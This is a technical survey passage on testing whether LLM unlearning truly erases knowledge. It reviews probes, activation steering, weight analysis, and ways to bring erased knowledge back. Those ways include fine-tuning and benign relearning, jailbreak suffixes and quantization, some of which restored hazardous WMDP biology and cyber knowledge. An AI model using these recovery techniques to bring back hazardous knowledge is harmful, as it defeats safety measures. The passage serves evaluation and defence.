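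Open questions are harder to mark because the model has to produce the fact itself. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives an example from TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. When a model was asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in, unlearning lowered the word overlap (ROUGE-L) between its answer and the true one from 1.00 to 0.20, and the probability of the true answer from 0.98 to 0.06. Both scores suggest forgetting, but the model had only reworded the answer, which still contained the word "English".

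Marking answers by meaning avoids this false pass. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) marked answers with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. It agreed with human markers on 85 to 93% of answers, depending on the language. In the three languages where they compared other markers, ROUGE-L agreed with the humans on only 62 to 68% of answers and GPT-5 on 94 to 96%.

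Yes-or-no questions can wrongly suggest that a model has kept erased knowledge. Turani and colleagues asked a model steered with GUARD-IT whether one of the authors it was meant to forget had written any books besides the two named in the question. The model correctly said yes, but it invented the title it gave as an example. A grader who checked only the "yes" would conclude that the model still knew the author's work.

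Rewording the questions is a weak test if the rewordings follow fixed patterns, as did those on which SSPU scored no better than guessing. Translating the questions can reveal much more. Xiang and colleagues translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish and taught Qwen2.5-7B about the authors in all five languages. They then trained it to prefer answers such as "I don't know" over the true answers to questions about two of the authors. The scores below, out of 100, are for questions about those two authors, averaged over five choices of the pair.

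| Language used for unlearning | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 100 | 95 | 97 | 92 |
| English | 7 | 92 | 50 | 78 | 43 |
| Chinese | 84 | 10 | 82 | 79 | 79 |
| German | 56 | 92 | 11 | 76 | 64 |
| All five | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After unlearning in English, the model could still answer nearly every question in Chinese, so testing only in English would wrongly suggest that the unlearning had succeeded. Forgetting spread most between languages that share a script or a language family.

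A low score in another language doesn't prove that a model has forgotten something either. Before any unlearning, a version of Qwen taught only in English scored 93 in English but 10 to 15 in the other languages. When Xiang and colleagues told it to reply in English, its score on German questions rose by 61 points, so it knew many answers it couldn't give in German. A thorough test should also ask in one language and request the answer in another.

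The probability of the forgotten answer can reveal knowledge that does not appear in the model's output, because the true answer may be almost as probable as the one the model writes. By this measure, an instruction to refuse, unlike GUARD-IT's rotation, left the true answers about as probable as before. The test should include paraphrases because, as the example of Hsiao Yun-Hwa shows, one wording can become much less probable while another replaces it. A high probability does not always mean that the model Learned the fact, since a model that never learned about Carmen Montenegro can guess some facts from her name. Comparison with the retrained reference shows how much of the probability comes from such guesses.

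### How a broken model can pass

Forget quality, the TOFU metric that compares an unlearned model with a retrained reference, gave a clear false pass in the GUARD-IT experiments. PDU, a rival method that trains the weights, reached a p-value of 0.58 on a three-billion-parameter Llama and the two-author forget set, far above the 0.05 needed to pass. But the resulting model's answers to the forget-set questions were largely incoherent. A classifier that estimates the probability that a text is clean rather than gibberish gave them an average of 0.42, compared with 0.90 for the original model and 0.84 for GUARD-IT.

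Model utility, TOFU's usual safeguard, didn't reveal the problem. PDU's utility was 0.64, only slightly below the original model's 0.67, because the damage was mostly confined to answers about the forgotten authors, which utility doesn't cover. Fluency checks therefore have to include answers to the forget-set questions.

Another method, GRUN, trains a gate and an edit to the activations for each request. On the same model and forget set, one version scored 0.99 for forgetting, while the retrained reference scored 0.62. That version's utility was 0.62, but its answers scored only 0.04 on the gibberish test. A forgetting score far above the reference's is a warning sign, because a model that had never seen the material would not score so high.

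MUSE, the benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter novels, has no measure of fluency. On the novels, all five trained methods that Turani and colleagues list appeared to forget perfectly, scoring zero both for reciting the text and for answering questions about it. But their scores on the retain set ranged from 0 to 52.7, compared with 74.5 for the retrained model.

Researchers can check a metric by applying it to models whose training they know. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) did this for 12 metrics with a small Llama model. It calls a metric faithful if the metric separates models that learned the material from models that didn't. A robust metric should not show the knowledge returning after a harmless change, such as storing the weights with fewer bits. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) extended the comparison to 20 metrics, using 30 models trained with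 the forget set and 30 without it. It warns that the robustness test can count damage to the model as a good result, because storing the weights with fewer bits can make a model write worse, which lowers its ROUGE score regardless of what the model knows.

### What probes can read

Testers train a probe at each layer of an unlearned model on some questions about the forgotten material, then try it on the rest. Most probes choose among fixed labels, but *Do LLMs Really Forget?* trains a decoder at every layer to write out the answer. On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, it found that unlearning had mostly made the models' output insensitive to the knowledge in their activations rather than erasing that knowledge.

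A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that an activation has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, and that $b$ is 1 if an author writes historical fiction and −1 if she writes romance. The next layer originally computes $a + b$, and unlearning changes this to

$$a + 0 \cdot b$$

The output no longer depends on the genre, but a probe that reads $b$ identifies the genre every time. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The model may not have used it even before unlearning.

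To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. Activation patching does this by copying activations from one run of a model into another. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* bases a score on this method. Of the 20 metrics tested, that score was the best at separating models with the knowledge from models without it.

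Information that a model no longer uses can still be a risk, because a small change to the weights or the prompt may make it usable again. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates how much of it remains by comparing activations from before and after unlearning. For a forgotten fact $Y$ and the original activations $A$, it splits the information that $A$ contains about $Y$ into two parts:

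$$I(Y; A) = \text{residual} + \text{unlearned}$$

The unlearned model's activations also contain the residual part, but not the unlearned part. Models with more residual information were more vulnerable to attacks that try to reconstruct the forgotten data, so the information probes detect seems to matter in practice.

But some of that information may not come from the forgotten data. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) made classifiers forget one of their classes. Their accuracy on that class soon dropped to zero, but linear probes could still identify it from the activations. Probes also identified the class fairly well in a model that had never seen it, because features learned from the other classes helped distinguish it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) instead reports that linear probes could not separate the forgotten class in classifiers retrained without it, but still could after several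 unlearning methods had reduced accuracy on the class to zero.

A probe can thus raise a false alarm in one setting and not in another, so testers need to run it on a reference model in each setting. Kaleem did so for the birth cities of invented people, which makes his probe results convincing. No retrained reference model exists for WMDP, so it is hard to tell how much a model would have learned about a hazardous subject from the rest of its training data. Powerful probes need particular care because they can learn facts from their own training data. If a decoder trains on ten of the twenty questions about the author Montenegro and is tested on the other ten, it may answer some of them from what it learned in training. Keeping all questions about one author in either the training set or the test set prevents this.

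Probes can also fail to find knowledge that a model still has. Linear probes miss anything stored nonlinearly, and in one of Kaleem's models they found nothing although brief fine-tuning brought part of the knowledge back. A probe that looks only at the last few layers could also miss knowledge that is still intact in earlier ones. Xiang and colleagues found that after unlearning, Qwen's activations barely changed in the first two-thirds of its layers and diverged sharply only in later ones. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) edited a model only at layer 30, and the model still answered 86.0% of the English forget-set questions. The paper's explanation is that earlier layers had already retrieved the facts.

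### Steering the answers back

If a push on the activations brings back the forgotten answers without supplying them itself, training had only suppressed them. Steering seems to draw on what a model already has, as the failed push towards Arabic suggested, but a badly chosen push could still make erased knowledge look as if it were still there. For example, a vector for historical fiction might make a model give that as Montenegro's genre even if the model had no information about her.

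Xiang and colleagues avoided this by computing the push from a different group of authors. They trained a copy of the original model to forget that group and averaged how this changed its activations on English questions about the group. The resulting direction represents forgetting in general and should contain no facts about the two authors being tested. They then shifted the first unlearned model's activations in the opposite direction, which recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and about 90% in Gemma 2 9B. The shift also restored answers in the other four languages, to varying degrees. Random directions of the same length recovered much less.

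The result is good evidence of suppression, since a few vectors computed from other authors can't supply the answers to forty questions about these two. The percentages are less certain because Xiang and colleagues chose the strength of the push by trying it on the forgotten questions, to find the most that anyone could recover. A tester who had to fix the strength in advance would probably recover less.

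The experiments also lack a useful control. The tests with random directions show that an arbitrary perturbation isn't enough, but they don't rule out guessing. A model that stops saying "I don't know" will start to guess, and some of its guesses will be right. Perturbing the activations of a model that had never learned about the two authors would show how many. Guessing can hardly explain a recovery of 90%, but it might account for part of the smaller recoveries.

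The experiment is also more useful as a test than as an attack, because computing the direction requires the model from before unlearning. A developer has that model, but an outsider usually doesn't, and an outsider who did could ask it the questions directly instead of attacking the unlearned model.

It is unclear how far the finding extends, because the knowledge came from fine-tuning, concerned only two authors at a time and consisted of simple facts. Learning to say "I don't know" may also be particularly easy to reverse. Xiang and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma with two methods that instead make the true answers less probable. The best results for the five languages were 42 to 81% with gradient ascent and 51 to 69% with NPO. The effect therefore isn't limited to trained refusals, though it seems weaker without them.

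A failure to bring the answers back would prove much less. Let $h_i$ be the original activation on question $i$. After unlearning it becomes

$$h_i + g + \varepsilon_i$$

where $g$ is the average change over all questions and $\varepsilon_i$ is the rest of the change on question $i$. Subtracting a single vector can cancel $g$ but leaves every $\varepsilon_i$ in place. In Qwen, $g$ stayed about the same size through most of the layers, while the $\varepsilon_i$ grew towards the output.

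Representation misdirection (RMU) is an extreme case, because it trains a layer's activations on all hazardous texts towards the same point. If it succeeded completely, no single vector could restore the differences between the texts at that layer. But the layers before the trained ones would be unchanged, and the later ones might still store the facts, so the test could give a false pass.

### Looking at the weights

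Researchers can partly read the weights of a model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$o = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + \dots + m_n v_n$$

The vectors $v_j$ are part of the weights, while the coefficients $m_j$ depend on the text. Multiplying $v_j$ by the matrix that converts the last activation into scores for the next token shows which tokens that vector makes more likely. For some vectors, the highest-scoring tokens clearly belong to one concept. For one vector, they include "Harry", "Hog", "Ministry" and "wand".

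Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, searched for such concept vectors in Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, which each have about 350,000 candidates. They had GPT-4 rate how clearly each vector's top 200 tokens pointed to one concept, then reviewed the highest-rated vectors by hand. They then added random noise to each remaining vector and kept it only if the model's answers about the concept changed substantially and its answers about other concepts didn't. The resulting benchmark, ConceptVectors, contains 285 vectors, each with questions about its concept.

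They then unlearned the concepts with several methods and measured how much the vectors had changed. They also ablated each concept vector directly, a baseline they call Needle. The results below are for Llama 2. Token overlap is the number of tokens in the vector's top 200 both before and after unlearning, divided by the number in either list. The last two columns give the ROUGE-L overlap between the model's answers before and after unlearning, so 1 means the answers haven't changed.

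| Method | Token overlap | Cosine similarity of the vector | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Preferring "I don't know" (DPO) | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| RMU, enhanced version | 0.722 | 0.921 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Rewriting facts in the MLPs (MEMIT) | 0.813 | 0.964 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
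| Ablating the concept vector (Needle) | 0.058 | 0.194 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, greatly changed the model's answers but barely changed its concept vectors. DPO and ordinary RMU did the same. MEMIT, which edits about 44,000 MLP vectors per concept, changed the answers more and the concept vectors somewhat.

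A weight test can pass a model that still knows the concept. Needle almost completely destroys the vector that the test examines, but the model's answers about the concept still overlap substantially with its answers before the edit, because other weights also store the knowledge. Needle has impressively little effect on other concepts, partly because Hong and colleagues had kept only vectors for which damage was specific to one concept.

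A model may have lost knowledge of a concept even if the concept's vector is unchanged. Hong and colleagues note that unlearning may have removed knowledge stored elsewhere, such as in the attention weights, which they didn't examine. They also chose concepts that are easy to locate, and other knowledge may have no clear vector.

Jailbreaks provide some evidence that the surviving vectors matter. For ten concepts with especially specific vectors, Hong and colleagues measured the coefficient $m_j$ of the concept vector as Llama 2 answered questions. It averaged 2.50 in the original model and 1.42 after DPO, which left the vector itself in place. An automated attack that adds a string of tokens to the prompt raised the coefficient to 2.92 in the DPO model, above its original level. A prompt in a less common language lowered it to 0.81, perhaps because the model uses other vectors for that language.

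On the same ten concepts, ablating the vector made Llama 2 much harder to jailbreak. At settings that preserved most answers about other concepts, jailbreaks recovered almost nothing of the original answers about the target concept. At similar settings, every other method except MEMIT left the model much easier to jailbreak than ablation did. These concepts favour ablation because a single vector holds more of the knowledge about each one than usual.

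A person can check every weight in a very small network, but not in a language model. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognise when a logical formula is true. A typical formula has four clauses and is true if any of them is true. Each clause plays the role of a concept, and is true if four particular inputs are all on. Some neurons detect particular clauses and others suppress false detections, and the weights of these neurons show directly which inputs belong to which clause.

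Kodama and colleagues then made the networks forget a clause using gradient ascent, task vectors or distillation. The task-vector method trains a copy to recognise the clause better, then applies the opposite of the resulting weight change to the original network. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on data without the clause. The team tuned each method so that the network never detected the target clause but still recognised the others.

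The cosine distance between the old and new weights for a clause was at most 0.002 after gradient ascent and at most 0.017 with the task vector, where 0 means the weights point the same way and 1 means they are perpendicular. The networks no longer detected the clause, but the pattern that encoded it was almost intact.

A small change in the weights can cause this. For example, a neuron might add up four inputs, each 0 or 1, and fire if the sum exceeds 3.5, so it detects the clause only when all four are 1. If training multiplies each weight by 0.85, the sum can't exceed 3.4 and the neuron never fires. The cosine distance between the old and new weights is zero, and a small increase in the weights would let the neuron detect the clause again.

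For the distilled networks, the distance was about 1, but this alone doesn't show that they lacked the clause. They started from new random weights, and two networks trained separately on the same formula can use different neurons for the same clause, so their weights could be just as far apart even if both had learned it. Retraining on all the clauses for up to 60 epochs gave better evidence. It restored the target in every network treated with gradient ascent or a task vector, but in none of the distilled ones.

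## Testing whether the concept comes back

Retraining separated the small networks that had kept a clause from those that had lost it. The same test works on language models, whose weights nobody can read in full. A tester briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model and measures how much of the lost knowledge returns. Fine-tuning can undo more complicated changes than steering the answers back, which can only undo a shift that many questions share. An attacker would also fine-tune a model whose weights are public. The result depends heavily on the training data and the amount of training. A poor choice of either can make a model appear to have kept knowledge it lost, or the reverse.

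### Choosing the training data

According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), testers usually fine-tune the model on a small part of the forget set or on related text. They train either all the weights or only low-rank adapters (LoRA). They can also test without fine-tuning by putting related material, such as a summary of a forgotten book, into the prompt.

Training on the forget set can teach the model the answers again. If a model trains on a sentence that gives Carmen Montenegro's genre and then names the genre correctly, it may have learned it from that sentence. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some published tests add so much new information that they may reteach the model the answers. They recommend that a test add as little information as possible. Counting the training steps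 until the knowledge returns doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how many steps a model without the knowledge would need.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, test the model on facts that are absent from the retraining data, so that retraining can't reteach the answers. They take facts that unlearning should have removed, chosen so that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the rest, and split them at random into two sets, $T$ and $V$. They then retrain the unlearned model on $T$ and test it on $V$. If unlearning only taught the model to withhold facts of this kind, training on $T$ can reverse that, and the answers to $V$ return as well. Since the retraining data doesn't contain those answers, they must come from the weights. Recovery on held-out facts is therefore the strongest evidence that a model still stores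 them.

Deeb and Roger define removal with the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights would be no different, apart from random variation in training, had the true answer been 1949 instead of 1948. In symbols, the mutual information between the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ and the answer $Y$ is zero:

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

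Nobody can compute this for billions of weights, but high accuracy on $V$ shows that it isn't zero.

### Comparing with a model that never knew

Retraining can raise a score without recovering any erased knowledge, for example by teaching the model the format of the questions. The best control for measuring how much of the gain comes from this is a model that never learned the facts and receives the same retraining.

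Suppose a model answered 54% of the held-out questions correctly before unlearning, 26% after it and 50% after retraining. A model that never knew the facts scores 30% after the same retraining. The share of the knowledge that came back is

$$\frac{50 - 30}{54 - 30} = 83\%$$

Without the control, dividing the gain by the original loss would give $(50-26)/(54-26) = 86\%$. The control makes little difference here, but it matters when little of the concept comes back. If the retrained model scored 32%, the result would be 21% without the control and 8% with it.

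Deeb and Roger's "recovery rate" is another measure, which divides the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model's accuracy stayed at 54%, the recovery rate in this example would be 93%, and even the model that never knew the facts would have a rate of 56%. Recovery percentages from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers also give the accuracies behind them.

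The share is also sensitive to chance. Deeb and Roger held out 157 questions in each run, and with that many questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about four points. In the example, a four-point error in the retrained score would change the share by 17 points.

Testers often try several training settings and report the highest score, so they have to do the same for the control. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model on some randomly generated birthdays and tested it on others it had never learned, its best score was 31.2%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. When testers have no model that never learned the facts, as with WMDP, they have to rely on the questions being independent of one another. Deeb and Roger therefore removed WMDP questions that shared information.

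### What comes back on held-out facts

Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: representation misdirection (RMU), gradient difference and training on wrong answers. The facts came from the filtered WMDP questions, broad categories of MMLU, and a list of twentieth-century events and their years. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, with 628 questions for $T$. They tried six learning rates for up to six passes through the data.

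By their measure, retraining brought back at least 88% of the accuracy with every method, as long as unlearning had lowered accuracy on retained questions by no more than 5%. On the historical events, even when they made RMU so strong that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, retraining still brought back much of the forgotten knowledge.

For birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a model that had never learned them would have a rate of about 32%, so these two methods may have removed almost all of this information. Facts added by fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than those learned in a model's original training. This is only one data set, but it suggests that success on TOFU, where models also learn the facts through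 fine-tuning, may overstate how well a method would work on hazardous knowledge.

To check that their test can detect well-hidden facts, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so the facts remained intact in the first half. The unlearning had to preserve other people's birthdays, so it had to hide the facts person by person. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays was 35% after unlearning and 83% after retraining.

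Passing the test doesn't prove that a method removed the facts. If the method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some of them might not bring back the others. The test is also unsuitable for skills such as programming, since nobody can divide a skill into independent facts.

Some methods, such as RepNoise and TAR, try to make fine-tuning ineffective. RepNoise adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, Deeb and Roger recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. TAR fails when the attacker trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. A tester should therefore vary the settings and try both kinds of training before concluding that knowledge doesn't come back.

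### Which models recover

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, gave the same modest amount of retraining to 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They grouped these models by how unlearning had changed the importance of each weight for predicting different texts. Their measure of importance, CoFi, is the squared gradient of the prediction loss $L$ with respect to weight $\theta_i$, averaged over $n$ texts:

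$$F_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

The table shows how much accuracy each group regained on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions.

| Where CoFi changed | Methods | Accuracy regained (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly anywhere | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| On hazardous and related texts, but little on general text | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
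| On general text too | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0.0 to 1.2 |

The model unlearned with RMU regained 27.4 points of accuracy, and the one unlearned with Adaptive-RMU, which scales the target to each activation, regained 30.2. The RMU model had lost 48% of its original accuracy during unlearning. If the original accuracy was about 59%, as in the closely related Llama-3-8B, the model lost about 28 points and regained nearly all of them.

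A small gain is a good sign only if the model had forgotten the material and still works on everything else. ATU, RSV and Obliviate had not made the model forget anything, so it had nothing to regain. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and LoKU+FILA had damaged the model so badly that it also failed on other subjects. A tester who looked only at the gain would pass all six methods.

Across the 11 models, those with larger changes in CoFi on hazardous text also recovered more (rank correlation 0.65). This is weak evidence that internal change makes forgetting easier to reverse. The three models that had forgotten nothing had nothing to regain, and they also had the smallest changes in CoFi, which by itself would produce a positive correlation. DPO changed CoFi more than RMU did, but the DPO model had lost only 9% of its accuracy, so it had little to recover. The experiment also had no control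 model that had never learned the material.

Replacing RMU's random target with a concept vector is unlikely to stop the concept from coming back. Dang and colleagues developed representational addition and ablation to study side effects, not to make unlearning harder to reverse. Addition also uses the same target shift for every text, so retraining that undoes the shift on some texts would probably undo it on others.

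A much larger study tested whether activations can predict recovery. For TOFU's twenty-author forget set, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, examined 398 unlearned models from eight methods. Their score, J-Access, estimates which words an activation $h$ at layer $\ell$ would lead the model to produce:

$$z = W_U\, \text{Norm}(J_\ell\, h)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ approximates the average effect of the later layers, and $W_U$ turns the result into a score for every token. A forgotten author counts as accessible if part of their name is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at some middle or late layer, even though the model doesn't output it. Song and colleagues scale this measure so that the original model gets 1 and the retrained reference gets 0. The median was 0.69, so the names were still largely accessible in most of the models.

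They then retrained a sample of these models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They trained the reference the same way as a control. Models with higher J-Access recovered in fewer steps (a correlation of −0.70) and revived more facts beyond what the reference gained (0.35). When the score also included words from the answers, the correlation with revived facts was 0.71 among models made with the same method. But the basic score's correlation was only 0.18 among models that had passed a test of their outputs, which are the models for which a prediction would be most useful.

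J-Access could not predict which facts would return. Its AUROC for individual facts was at most 0.56, close to guessing, even when the score included words from the answers. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route shared by many facts and that retraining on a few of them reopens it for the rest. This would also explain why training on $T$ brings back $V$.

Training a model to lower its J-Access score reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.55 but raised the share of revived facts from 28% to 39%. The model apparently still stored the names but had learned to keep them out of the measured tokens. A developer who trains against a probe can no longer use that probe as independent evidence of erasure.

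Recovery can also vary widely between versions of the same method. The revival rate was zero for versions of RMU that an activation-patching test had rated as deep erasure, but 70% for versions rated as shallow. Song and colleagues give no utility scores for these versions, so damage to the model may partly explain the zero rate.

### Retraining on harmless text

Knowledge can return even when the new training data doesn't contain the answers. Hu, Fu and colleagues call this benign relearning in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024). After they retrained an unlearned model on public medical articles, it gave harmful information about bioweapons. In another experiment, retraining a model on descriptions of Harry Potter characters made it reproduce an unlearned passage from one of the novels.

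In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) retrained models on different texts for the same number of steps and took the best recovery score along the way. Texts on the same topic as the forgotten material lost most of the advantage they had in an earlier benchmark, BLUR, which had seemed to show that a shared topic explains the recovery. For Harry Potter, meaningless "lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as descriptions of the characters. BLUR's retraining sets differed in size, so one pass through a larger set gave the model more training steps. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single measurement at the end can miss the peak.

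To separate topic from wording, Yoon and colleagues made a model forget ten TOFU authors and then asked for each author's full name, giving details such as the place and date of birth. One retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors. Another asked for the full names of different authors, whom the model had not been told to forget. They measured the similarity of two strings as

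$$1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into the other. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the name questions about different authors and 0.23 for the other questions about the same authors.

With all three unlearning methods tested, retraining on name questions about different authors restored more of the forgotten knowledge than retraining on questions about the forgotten authors themselves. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the name questions brought back forgotten names within a few training steps, while the questions about the forgotten authors brought back none, even though they contain the authors' names. One gives Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's name together with his place of birth. A tester who retrained only on text about the forgotten subject could therefore wrongly conclude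 that the knowledge was gone.

Unlearning apparently suppressed the wrong part of the answer. Gradient ascent raised the loss much more on the stock phrase that introduces the name than on the name itself. Retraining on similarly worded answers restored the phrase, and the model then produced the name again.

To address this, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the forget-set questions in many forms before unlearning. After 50 unlearning steps with the rewritten questions, retraining restored no names. The model also forgot sooner, which left less time for damage to its other knowledge. Its average score on retained authors was 0.31, compared with 0.16 without rewriting. But the retraining questions kept the original wording, so an attacker who also varied the wording might recover more.

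The choice of harmless text also matters when the unlearned knowledge is hazardous. Tian and Zhou's *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* unlearned biology from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model on texts from the forget set or on Wikitext. The paper's own method, ALMPU, combines RMU with learned perturbations to the attention heads that respond most to hazardous text. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, which was 64.6% before unlearning.

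| Method | After unlearning | After 10 forget-set texts | After 50 forget-set texts | After 500 Wikitext texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.1% | 48.4% | 63.9% | 31.5% |
| NPO | 30.0% | 53.0% | 64.0% | 60.2% |
| ALMPU | 29.9% | 33.3% | 57.8% | 31.9% |

NPO lost its effect even when the new text had nothing to do with biology, so a user who fine-tuned such a model for an innocent purpose could accidentally restore the hazardous knowledge. RMU kept its effect after fine-tuning on Wikitext, but not after fine-tuning on 50 texts from the forget set. RMU uses Wikitext as its retain set, so the model already processes such text almost normally, and further training on it should change the weights little. Harmless text that differs from the retain set would be a harder test. Fifty texts from the forget set could hardly have taught the model enough to raise its score by 35 points, though they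 may have taught it a few answers, and the experiment had no control for this.

### Why retraining works so quickly

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* attributes the quick recovery to the directions along which unlearning changes activations. Principal component analysis of Llama-3.1-8B's activations on forget-set text showed that a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Unlearning changed activations mainly along the dominant directions. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change along those directions, but much less of the change along the minor ones.

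The paper's theory is that both unlearning and retraining move activations fastest along the directions in which they already vary most. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along direction $k$, the average squared change from unlearning is roughly proportional to $\sigma_k^2$. The share of that change that retraining reverses in $n$ steps is about

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, n}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. For example, if $c\,\sigma_k^2\, n = 3$ for a dominant direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is 0.03 and retraining reverses only 3%. Reversing 95% there would take a hundred times as many steps. The derivation treats training as linear, and it assumes that the retraining data share their dominant directions with the forget set.

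This is why the paper's method, MCU, computes the forget loss only on the minor components. CIR, an existing technique, removes dominant components from the gradient updates. The paper tested MCU and CIR with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes MLP outputs to be perpendicular to their original values. It retrained the models on 80% of the facts and tested them on the rest. These are the results for cybersecurity, where the original model scored 57.6%. It scored 65.1% on MMLU.

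| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| RMU with both | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with both | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

MCU barely helped RMU by itself, but adding it to CIR lowered the score after retraining by 7.2 points for RMU and 5.6 for MLP Breaking. The paper emphasises the gain from retraining, which fell from 17.0 to 5.7 points for MLP Breaking when MCU was added. The score after retraining is a fairer comparison, because about half of that fall came from the model with both techniques starting at a higher score. With CIR alone, MLP Breaking started at 20.2%, which is below chance, so part of its later rise may only be a return to chance.

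A control supports the claim that dominant directions matter. Removing the same number of middle-ranked or random directions instead gave cybersecurity scores of 36.9% and 37.6% after retraining, about the same as with CIR alone. On biology, MLP Breaking with both techniques reached only 26.4% after retraining, close to guessing. These results are much better than RMU's, but they were measured after a limited amount of retraining. Filtering the hazardous texts out of the original training data is more durable, if a developer can still do it.

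*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion by comparing activations before and after unlearning. Models regained lost abilities quickly when the main directions of their activations had stayed largely the same, but with difficulty or not at all when their activations had drifted substantially. Both kinds of model could score similarly on their outputs. But performance had collapsed in both cases, so failure to recover may partly reflect permanent damage, as with the damaged models that Ataee and Triantafillou tested.

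### Rounding the weights

Quantizing a model can also bring back forgotten knowledge, without any training. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of levels, 16 with four bits and 256 with eight. Suppose the four-bit levels are 0.1 apart and unlearning lowers a weight from 0.23 to 0.21. Both values round to 0.2, so quantization erases the change. With eight bits over the same range, the levels are about 0.006 apart, and the two values remain distinct.

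In this example, a change of 0.02 would move only about one weight in five to a different 4-bit level. Unlearning usually makes small changes to many weights, because larger changes would harm the model's other abilities. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) notes that the spacing between 4-bit levels is often larger than these changes. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that in some settings quantization brought back more than 80% of the forgotten knowledge.

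If quantization restores the forgotten knowledge, that is unusually clear evidence that the model still held it, because rounding adds no information about the forgotten material. The test is also easy to run, since it needs neither training nor forget-set data.

Rounding the weights to fewer bits can also partly reverse activation-based unlearning. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, a small informal experiment, tested a model unlearned with RMU. The model gave the true answers to forget-set questions an average probability of 0.067 before rounding, 0.083 with 8-bit weights and 0.649 with 4-bit weights. The original model gave them 0.992 and the retrained reference gave them 0.104, so by the earlier formula, 4-bit rounding restored about 61% of the knowledge. *KUDA* (2026), which also works by shifting activations, reports that its forgetting mostly survived 8-bit and 4-bit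 rounding, although 4-bit rounding somewhat reduced the model's other abilities.

One remedy is to make the weight changes large enough to survive rounding. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* trains low-rank matrices and scales up their effect, which concentrates the change instead of spreading it over all the weights. This preserved unlearning better than ordinary fine-tuning did. *QUAIL* adds a loss that penalises output scores too close to those the unlearned model should move away from, which pushes more weights past a rounding boundary.

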